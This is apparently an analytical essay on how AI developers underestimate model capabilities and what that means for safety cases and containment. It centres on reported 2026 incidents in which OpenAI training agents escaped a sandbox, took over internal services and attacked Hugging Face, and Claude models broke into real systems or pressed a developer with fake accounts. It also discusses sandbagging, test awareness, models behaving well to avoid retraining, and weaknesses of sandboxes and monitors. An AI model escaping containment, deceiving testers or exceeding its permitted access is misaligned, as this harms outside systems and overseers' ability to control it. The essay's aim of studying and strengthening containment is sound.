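The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Alexander Barry argued in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that nobody should have been surprised that the models could carry out such an attack. Barry cited five sets of hacking tests and assessments by outside experts. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Sol could take over its 32-step simulated corporate network, a task the institute estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular had seen Sol find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Barry distinguishes the models' ability to attack a real company from their choice to do so.

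Barry was writing with hindsight, and other experts had drawn more cautious conclusions from some of the same results. Sol completed the simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. The Institute judged that Sol could attack at least small companies with weak security, but warned that its simulations were much simpler than real networks. Irregular still saw limitations against well-defended targets. The published evidence made an attack like the one on Hugging Face plausible but did not establish that the models could carry it out.

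OpenAI should have designed its containment for the capabilities Sol plausibly had. OpenAI had itself warned in June, when it announced that Sol was below the Critical threshold, that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

OpenAI also had more direct evidence from inside the company.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp how significant this was |
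| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that they had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |

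By 5 July OpenAI's agents had already broken into the service, so the company no longer had to estimate whether they could. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI's repairs would have been enough only if the agents couldn't find any more flaws, so the company may still have been underestimating them, even with evidence of what they could do.

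The software developer Simon Willison (2026) sympathises with OpenAI over the earliest signs, because he can see how a company might miss that a tiny share of its training agents were leaving each other messages. That is a reasonable defence for May, but a weaker one for July, when OpenAI had opened a security incident and knew that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure.

OpenAI may also have received explicit warnings. According to a summary by OODA Loop, the Financial Times reported that people had warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while". These accounts come from anonymous sources and don't establish who received the warnings or how specific they were.

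### Rogue models or poor security?

Some experts think talk of "rogue" AI distracts from OpenAI's own decisions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", although it cheated. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the goal and deliberately removed safeguards. A writer for the security blog WeLiveSecurity called the incident a human failure to control AI agents.

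Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, defended the word "rogue" in a narrower sense. He thought it applied because the agents went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not because they had developed malicious goals. METR's later findings support him. The agents often recognised that they were outside their task, but most of their actions were still aimed at passing the test. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the group.

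Other critics blame ordinary security failings. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that companies running high-risk systems, such as nuclear plants, often disconnect them physically from the internet. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents hadn't needed access to the shared service, because people could have fetched the software for them. He also thought proper monitoring would have revealed the escape immediately. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the computer scientist Daniel Alabi criticises OpenAI for judging the model's intent at the start of the test but not reassessing the risk as the agents gained new abilities.

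Security researchers who studied the attack also found that it used old techniques and was easy to notice, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. If they are right, OpenAI could have prevented the attack with familiar precautions, without predicting any extraordinary new ability.

But a company that underestimates its models has less reason to take those precautions. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said that companies had run tests like this for years, but that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to harm real systems. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Carelessness at OpenAI can't explain those cases, but they might have happened because the companies were still using testing practices that suited weaker models.

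### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI's new containment rules prohibit high-risk agents from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. The company is adding independent layers of protection so that one broken component won't release a model. It also now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as Sol. The July tests had no such monitoring. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though the company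 made that estimate after learning what to look for.

In training, OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising impossible tasks and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

The company has also changed how staff should respond to warnings. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a good reason to let it continue if the alert was severe enough. METR's investigation did not cover whether these changes are adequate.

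### Would better estimates have prevented it?

A better estimate might have helped before the tests began. If OpenAI had expected its agents to break into the shared service, it would have had a strong reason to disconnect that service from the internet. If it had suspected that the research model was Critical, its policy would have called for much stronger protections, like those it introduced for Astra in August. So underestimation was probably one of the causes, but it can't explain why OpenAI let the June test continue after tracing the alert to its agents, or why it resumed testing two days after finding that they had taken over an internal service.

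The argument for stricter standards depends on developers choosing safeguards according to their estimates of capability. In this case, OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than its own evidence warranted. A company could correctly decide that its models are twice as capable as their test scores suggest and still contain them no better, if it left its test environment unchanged and let staff dismiss the same alerts.

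A stricter standard could still have prevented the attack if OpenAI had built it into the environment from the start. Agents with no route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face, even if everyone at OpenAI had misread the warnings. The incident therefore supports containment that doesn't depend on accurate estimates of AI capabilities more than it supports raising those estimates.

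## What must alignment evidence show if capability may be higher than measured?

A developer that can't be sure its model is too weak to do serious harm needs another reason to consider it safe. The developer can rely on restraints, as OpenAI did in July, or offer evidence that the model would not misuse its abilities. Underestimating the model's capabilities can undermine both.

### Four arguments for safety

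In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four groups, which they illustrated with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), or because this particular robber doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). With AI, a trusted AI adviser would do the vouching. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the four arguments in roughly that order as models became more capable.

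Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 60 or higher on a 100-point scale of hacking skill. The developer measures a model at 50, but its true score is 80.

The inability argument is now false. To make it, the developer had experts list possible attacks and design safer stand-in tasks, then trained the model on demonstrations of those tasks. The model still failed them. Those failures showed that the model was harmless only if the training had brought out everything it could do and the experts had thought of the attacks that mattered. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of each task, since a model that fails even those is probably far from managing a real attack. Here a 10-point margin was too small, and the developer would have needed more than 30 points.

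The control argument may survive, depending on how capable the people who tested the restraints were. If experts who could attack at a level of 90 failed to get past them, a model at 80 probably will too. If the experts were at 70, nobody knows whether the restraints would hold against an attack at 80. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes a similar point about models that manipulate people: once a model is about as capable as human experts, a developer can hardly claim that its testers have tried the worst the model could do. Safety cases for such models would have to rely on the models' trustworthiness.

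A trustworthiness argument could still be right, because a model that would never attack anyone is as safe at a capability level of 80 as at 50. But the developer gathered its evidence on tasks chosen for a model at 50, and a rare lapse can do more damage at 80.

How far a developer should defer to an AI adviser depends on whether the developer has underestimated the adviser or the model it is judging. An adviser that is more capable than expected may give better advice, provided it is honest. But if the model being judged is more capable than expected, the adviser may not be able to judge it reliably, even if it can reliably judge models at the measured level (a capability score of 80 rather than 50, for example).

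A developer may hope that several arguments together will make up for the weakness of each. Suppose it has three, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and any one of them would be enough. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer has badly underestimated the model, and that each argument would then have a 60% chance of failing. If each argument's overall chance of failure stays at 10%, the chance that all three fail is

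$$0.05 \times 0.6^3 + 0.95 \times 0.074^3 \approx 0.011,$$

which is 11 times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the one shared mistake about capability.

### The move away from inability

Anthropic's published safety cases increasingly concern alignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by that summer. Until then, Anthropic's policy had mostly applied to misuse by people, and the team described the report as practice for later obligations about misalignment. In February 2026, Anthropic based its safety case on what it expected from experience with earlier models and their training, and on the results of its alignment tests.

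The August 2026 report made eight main claims, most of them about how likely misalignment is and whether Anthropic would catch it. But the first is still about inability, namely that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence comes from tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

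The case therefore depends less on whether the models could do serious harm than on whether they could do it unnoticed. That ability is especially hard to rule out by testing because, as Mowshowitz points out, a model that was good at concealment might also hide that skill from testers.

OpenAI had to stop using an inability argument more abruptly in August, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking.

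### Does good behaviour carry over to harder tasks?

Clymer and colleagues describe two reasons why a model might behave well in tests and badly in use. The conditions may change, for instance because millions of users try harder than the testers did to make the model misbehave. Or a very rare input that the testers never tried may set off a catastrophic failure.

Underestimating a model makes both problems worse. Testers who want to see how a model behaves under pressure will give it tasks they think are hard for it. If the model is more capable than they believe, it may complete those tasks easily, and they won't learn how it behaves when it struggles. Users will then find out what it can do and give it harder work.

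There are signs that task difficulty affects whether models misbehave. In July, OpenAI's agents concentrated their forbidden discussions on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. In a spring 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a model that was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and whose earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already found both problems in testing and described them in earlier system cards, but it still failed to prevent the harm they could do in a capable model connected to the internet.

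None of these cases isolates the effect of difficulty, because the models in the hacking tests were also running without their usual safeguards. Greater capability could even improve behaviour, since a more capable model finds fewer tasks impossible and may understand its instructions better. A developer that has underestimated a model has less evidence about how the model will behave, but can't assume that it will behave worse than the tests showed.

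Experience with earlier models is also harder to apply if nobody knows how far ahead the new one is. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index. Mowshowitz equates that gap to about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems that had come up in Anthropic's own research, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 looks like a good guide to how Model 2 will behave if judged by the index, but a weaker one if judged by the research test.

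### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can distort results, as Anthropic showed when it trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. The retrained model cheated more than the original on a set of coding problems called ImpossibleCode. When the researchers presented the problems as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less and often reasoned that it was expected to hold back. Presenting the problems this way had made no significant difference before the retraining. Awareness distorted the result only when the model also had a motive to please the grader, so this kind of test is least reliable for models with that motive, which are the ones developers most need to catch.

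Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look good. Researchers at OpenAI found that a model may recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it should follow dangerous instructions. By the end of capability training, some models reasoned so elaborately about how they might be graded that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A single percentage for evaluation awareness may therefore not mean much.

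A model may also behave worse because it treats its environment as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude broke into real systems. In each, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access.

The same uncertainty can make better behavior in tests hard to interpret. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic both found newer models better behaved but disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. An improvement from training should largely carry over to real use, while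 much of an improvement from test awareness may disappear there.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerously misaligned. Its tests would catch such a model 95% of the time, unless the model recognised them and behaved well throughout. An aligned model would always pass. If the model passes, the remaining chance that it is misaligned depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to recognise the tests.

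| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the tests | Chance that a model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

As with doubts about sandbagging, recognition can't raise the estimate above the original 10% without positive evidence of deception. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* provides some such evidence for an older model. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, but it sometimes gave auditors false measurements, and sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

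A model might also reason about how training will change it. If it expects a grader to mark down the answer it believes is right, it might give the answer the grader expects instead, so that training won't remove its honesty. A model could preserve bad goals by the same reasoning.

If a model can foresee how its answers in training will change it, it may behave well to avoid being changed. Developers normally treat good behaviour in training as a sign that the training worked, so a developer that underestimates this ability will trust that behaviour too much.

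### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in October 2025 and again in February 2026. In the spring it kept that rating for a new model but judged the risk to be higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its rating to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its main argument probably still supported a rating of "very low", but raised the rating to allow for greater uncertainty. It also retroactively changed the February rating to "low". Mowshowitz thinks this makes "very low" hard to defend, and he leans towards "medium". He knows of no strict definition of these terms, so we can't tell from the new rating how much more likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe has become.

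Anthropic listed four ways in which its case could be wrong:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.
- Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models are scaled up.
- Evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expected.

All but the last involve, at least in part, underestimating what a model can do.

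The incidents also cast doubt on whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. It found three of them in July, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. According to Mowshowitz, it made that search only after OpenAI's disclosures. It found the fourth in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January, but Anthropic didn't know about it when it rated the risk "very low" in February. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as severe.

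Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact the text, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

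In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests.

An outside reviewer can reasonably accept a conclusion while doubting the argument for it, as METR also did with Anthropic's February case on automated research. But the reviewer must then rely on other evidence, such as the lack of a catastrophe from models already in use. That evidence is less reassuring about a much more capable new model.

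### Before or after capability is known?

Most companies' policies require more evidence of safety as measured capability rises. This avoids wasted effort. Nobody needs proof that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is aligned, because it is so far from being able to cause a catastrophe. But a model whose capability is underestimated gets less scrutiny than it needs.

The alternative is to demand evidence of alignment before anyone knows how capable a model is. The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for this, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test of their capabilities. Similarly, Mowshowitz writes that if the danger is greatest during a company's own use of a new model, the main safety review should perhaps come before that use.

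Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely inside the company, and first tried it in settings with better controls. But the review was much shorter than usual and consisted mainly of discussions among key staff. Most or all of the evidence in such an early review comes from previous versions of the model.

Some of these limits are unavoidable, because a developer can't observe how a model behaves without running it. A strict rule requiring proof of alignment before running a model would prevent the developer from ever collecting that proof.

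A workable rule would base the required alignment evidence and restraints on the highest capability that is still plausible at each stage. Before the first tests, a new model's capability might be anywhere from 40 to 90 on some scale, so the developer would treat it as a 90 and run it only under strong restraints. If good tests narrowed the range to between 45 and 55, the developer could require much less. If they narrowed it only to between 50 and 80, the developer would need the alignment evidence appropriate to a model at 80, even if its best estimate was 65.

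### What would a stricter standard ask for?

A developer could run more tests. If a model completes $n$ independent trials without misbehaving, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less often than about $3/n$. So 3,000 clean trials support a rate below 1 in 1,000. A model with 10 million opportunities to do harm each year could still take up to 10,000 of them. To support a rate below 1 in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million clean trials, and even those would prove little if the model recognised them all as tests.

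The incident rate also depends on which transcripts the developer counts. Four incidents in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts come to about one in 120 million. But three of them came from the 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. Most of the other transcripts may have offered no opportunity to break into anything. A more capable model will find opportunities that a weaker one would miss, so it can cause more incidents even if its inclinations are the same.

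A stricter standard could instead lower the probability of catastrophe that the developer is allowed to accept. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of such a limit and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation. Underestimation is a reason to lower the limit when greater capability would make the worst outcome worse. If a model could do 100 times as much damage as the developer thought, the probability has to be 100 times lower to keep the expected loss the same. But a lower limit doesn't by itself make the model safer. The developer still has to show that the model meets the limit, and may do so by repeating the same analysis with more optimistic assumptions.

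The record of underestimation most strongly supports asking for a different kind of evidence, one that would still count if the model is more capable than measured. Developers can look for some of it in the training itself. Anthropic has a Claude Mythos model check its reinforcement learning tasks for incentives to seek power, and those incentives don't depend on estimates of the trained model's abilities. But Mowshowitz notes that this check assumes the trained model will do each task as intended, and a more capable model may find shortcuts that the checker missed.

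Developers can also check their alignment tests by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the tests catch them. Success would be encouraging, though it might not carry over to a more capable model that became misaligned on its own.

Better evidence may take years to develop. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 possible safety arguments, and none got full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. They thought that ruling out deliberate deception by advanced models would probably require fundamental research advances. A standard that required proof of non-deception now would in practice forbid some models.

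One of their proposals, which needs no new science, is for independent experts to write a "risk case" arguing that a system is dangerous, which regulators would weigh against the developer's safety case. The experts could be told to assume that the model's capability is at the top of its plausible range, which is 80 for the model measured at 50. They would then reject the inability argument and ask how skilled the people who tested the restraints had been. They would count evidence of good behaviour only if the tasks were hard enough to challenge a model at 80 and the model was unlikely to have recognised the test.

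## What should containment measures assume about a model's capability?

Developers have to contain a new model before they know how capable it is. To test whether it can break out of a closed environment, they have to run it in one, and that environment needs to hold even if the answer is yes. So they have to decide how strong to make the environment without the test result they would need to judge that.

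This circularity is worse for some capabilities than for others. Knowing how to grow a virus doesn't help a model escape a sandbox, so a developer can test that knowledge in an ordinary one. Skill at hacking, working unsupervised or manipulating people affects whether the sandbox can contain the model. OpenAI warned in 2025 that models that can bypass sandboxes and monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered models that undermine control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

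OpenAI had this problem with Astra that August, when it announced stricter controls only after tests had shown they might be needed. It also promised to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that run its riskier tests, because a developer's own isolated network does not secure a model that someone else is testing.

Models also need containment during training. During reinforcement learning, a model may already be using tools and making many attempts at each task, and it may become more capable within a week. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testing a finished model may be too late if a misaligned one can escape control during training.

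### Four possible assumptions

Since the test result isn't available in time, a developer has to assume some level of capability. The choices run from lenient to strict.

| Assumed capability | What the containment must withstand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The measured level | A model as capable as the last test showed | Any error or later improvement leaves it too weak |
| The measured level plus a margin | A model some multiple more capable | The margin is an estimate and can be too small |
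| The strongest plausible level | The most capable model that the evidence allows | Someone has to decide what is plausible |
| Unlimited capability | Anything that is physically possible | It may rule out any useful work with the model |

It is hard to defend designing containment for only the capability that tests measure, because tests show the least a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that protections must go further, although nobody can be certain how much further. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to OpenAI calling its test results a lower bound, because "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". Anyone designing containment does need an upper bound, and if tests can't supply one, the developer has to base it on something else, such as the amount of computing power that went into the model or the abilities of the best human experts.

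Assuming that a model has unlimited capability is a useful exercise. A developer can ask which of its safeguards would still work against a model that could find every flaw in every program. Software barriers would fail, but unplugging the network cable would still work. The assumption becomes unworkable when the developer wants to use anything the model produces, since a model with no limits might hide something harmful in any piece of code or advice.

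### What engineers design for

Structural engineers use safety factors. Under US aviation rules for large aircraft, they work out the heaviest load they expect a structure to bear in service and multiply it by 1.5. The structure must carry that larger load for at least three seconds without failing. The rules require an additional factor for parts whose strength is uncertain, likely to deteriorate or variable from one part to the next. US workplace rules require scaffolds to hold at least four times the intended load, and the ropes on some hanging scaffolds to hold six times. A lower factor suits aircraft because extra strength adds weight and engineers know the loads unusually well.

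AI developers can borrow the idea of a safety factor from engineering, but not the numbers. A factor of 1.5 has a definite meaning for a beam because its load and strength are measured in the same unit. A model's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, and nobody measures sandboxes that way. A model can also search for the weakest point in its sandbox, which a load on a wing can't do. Making every part of a wing 50% stronger than necessary makes the wing safer, but a sandbox with twice the usual protections may be no safer if its developers forget one connection.

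Nuclear security is a closer parallel because the danger comes from an intelligent opponent. Regulators specify a design-basis threat, which is the attacker a site must be able to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, may strike at several points at once, and may have help from an insider. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the details of the attackers' strength are secret. Nuclear plants regularly test their defences against mock attackers.

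A design-basis threat for AI would describe a single model's skill, and also how many copies might work together, for how long, with which tools and passwords, and how much they might know about their containment. In July 2026, OpenAI would have needed containment designed for hundreds of cooperating agents, but a rating of one agent's hacking ability didn't indicate that need.

This approach also avoids the circularity, because regulators rely on what they know about attackers in general and don't have to test the ones who will eventually come. An AI developer could similarly start from its strongest existing models and allow for expected progress. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes a form of mock attack in which the company's strongest models tried to get past its containment. But a model in training may become stronger than the ones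 that tested the containment, so the developer still needs a safety margin.

The nuclear design-basis threat has an upper limit. US plant owners don't have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, because that is the government's responsibility. Such a limit invites pressure to set it low. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consultation with industry during a revision of the threat had created the appearance that some of the changes were based on what was feasible for the plants rather than on the terrorist threat. An AI developer that writes its own design-basis threat has an even more direct interest in keeping it affordable, and it is much less clear who would deal with a model that exceeded it.

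Anthropic already takes a similar approach to theft. Its July 2026 policy recommends that once AI can automate research, companies protect their models against the "strongest plausible threat actors" outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Anthropic also wants protection against malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive. These assumptions are about people who might steal or misuse a model, but a developer would need an equally specific description of what the model itself might attempt.

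### Working out a margin

A simple margin has to allow for two kinds of change after a test. Models may improve before the next test, and people may find better ways to bring out what an existing model can already do. If $\Delta$ is the time between tests, $d$ is the time that capability takes to double, and $e$ is a factor for later elicitation, the margin is

$$M = e \times 2^{\Delta/d}.$$

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months, time horizons double every four months, and better elicitation could double the measured horizon. The margin is then $2 \times 2^{6/4}$, or about 5.7. If the last test found a time horizon of 16 hours, containment should withstand a model with a horizon of about 91 hours. For a model that nobody trains any further, the growth term disappears and the margin is 2.

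The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Margin if $e = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 3.5 months | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 months | 8 | 16 |

In early 2025, METR's original paper on time horizons put the doubling time at about seven months. METR later estimated that horizons grew sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, a doubling time of about three and a half months. A developer that relied on the older figure would have chosen a margin of 3.6 when it needed 6.6, and so built containment for little more than half the capability it faced. Halving the doubling time squares the growth term. METR also estimates that Anthropic's overall progress has sped up. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, the required margin would rise from 6.6 to about 22.

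More frequent tests reduce the margin. At the rate METR measured up to January 2026, testing every three months instead of six reduces it from 6.6 to 3.6, though testers then have less time for each round. A developer can also schedule tests by progress instead of by date. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic did a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, that assessment is due after about seven and a half months. If progress is twice as fast, it is due in half the time, so growth between tests stays near fourfold. This works only if the company can measure progress accurately and finishes each assessment quickly. Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month.

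The elicitation factor is mostly guesswork. Anthropic did a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, even if the model hadn't changed. It explained that it counted months because it had no better way to measure the effect of those improvements.

The formula also treats the latest measurement as exact. The top of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the central estimate. A developer that wants to cover the strongest plausible model has to allow for that error too. Suppose the central estimate is still 16 hours but the top of the interval is 55 hours, the doubling time might be two months, and better elicitation might quadruple the result. The containment then has to withstand a horizon of $55 \times 8 \times 4 = 1{,}760$ hours, most of a working year, instead of 91 hours.

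That calculation assumes that three estimates are badly wrong at once. This would be very unlikely if the errors were unrelated, but they may have a common cause. For instance, a new training method could both speed up progress and make the old tests less accurate.

Even a very large margin above a model's last test score can fail, because multiplying the score doesn't account for an ability the test never measured. Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers rely on weaker "precursor" abilities to warn them of dangerous ones. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between tests. A single advance could also produce both at once, leaving no warning.

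### What developers' policies assume

Developers used to specify their safety margins in numbers. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power and for a sixfold buffer. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal at the time. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's original 2023 framework called for tests at every twofold increase.

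None of these companies kept its fixed multiple. OpenAI had dropped the twofold rule by April 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no fixed multiple in its main text, and Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Google still has what it calls a safety buffer, but its rules for assessing risk no longer put a figure on it. Since February 2025, the rules have let Google DeepMind test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. The April 2026 version also lets the company update an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the main threshold and the risk is acceptable. That version also added lower thresholds for less severe risks, which give the company some earlier warnings.

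An adjustable margin makes sense when the doubling time can halve within a year or so, but outsiders can't tell whether the company's margin is large enough. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and without a defined level of acceptable risk, nobody can say how large the margin should be.

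Since 2025, developers have also treated a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold when they couldn't rule out that it had. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI did much the same in July when it released ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that kind of help. In August, Google added precautions to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an alert threshold for such weapons.

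Anthropic had a formal rule that if it couldn't show a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. It then had to check that the model didn't need the next level of protection as well. OpenAI has a similar rule for sandbagging. If testers can't overcome it, they can use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried.

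These rules put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model is weak, which is right when tests are unreliable. But in 2025 they mainly protected against people who might misuse or steal a model, and did less to contain the model itself during development. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned models during development only if a model had reached the Critical capability level or the company forecast that it would. Google requires its deployment safeguards for external use and, for some risks, for high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

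After the July incident, OpenAI began to base containment on a model's stage of development as well as its measured capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also revising its framework that August. By October, it was training and testing its frontier models in offline environments. OpenAI explained that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates the safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When staff start to use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale.

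Starting every frontier model offline largely removes the circularity, because nobody has to know what a model can do before deciding to isolate it.

### Can anyone prove that a program is harmless?

Containment would be easier if a developer could check a model in advance and run it only if it was harmless. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no procedure can do this for every possible program. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

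Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, which could examine any program and correctly answer whether running it would harm people. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run $T$ on $I$ in a simulation that can't hurt anyone.
2. When $T$ finishes, do something harmful.

The new program does harm only if $T$ eventually stops. We could therefore use the harm checker to determine whether $T$ stops, for every $T$ and $I$. Turing proved that this is impossible, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

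Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that containing it would require predicting what it will do.

The proof is sound, but it covers less than the title suggests. It shows that no checker can be right about every program, but a developer only has to contain its own system. Some programs are easy to prove harmless, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. A checker can also avoid the problem by answering "I don't know". If it approves only programs it can prove safe, it will reject many harmless ones but never approve a dangerous one.

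Turing's result also applies to ordinary software. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever delete a file, but operating systems can protect files without predicting what programs will attempt, by denying programs access to them. Containment can work the same way, by limiting what a model can reach.

The theorem does give developers a reason not to rely entirely on predicting a model's behaviour. In practice, their ability to predict it is even more limited than the theorem implies, because nobody can prove much about what a current language model will do, even though it runs on a finite computer.

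### Containment that depends less on skill

Some safeguards become weaker as a model becomes more skilled. The time-horizon formula gives a rough idea of how quickly they weaken, if we measure a software barrier by how long a skilled person would need to get through it. If a developer builds a 91-hour barrier to contain a model with a 91-hour horizon, the barrier fails half the time. To reduce the chance of failure to 1%, the developer needs a barrier that would take a skilled person about 9,000 hours if $\beta$, the steepness of the formula's curve, is 1, or about 900 hours if it is 2.

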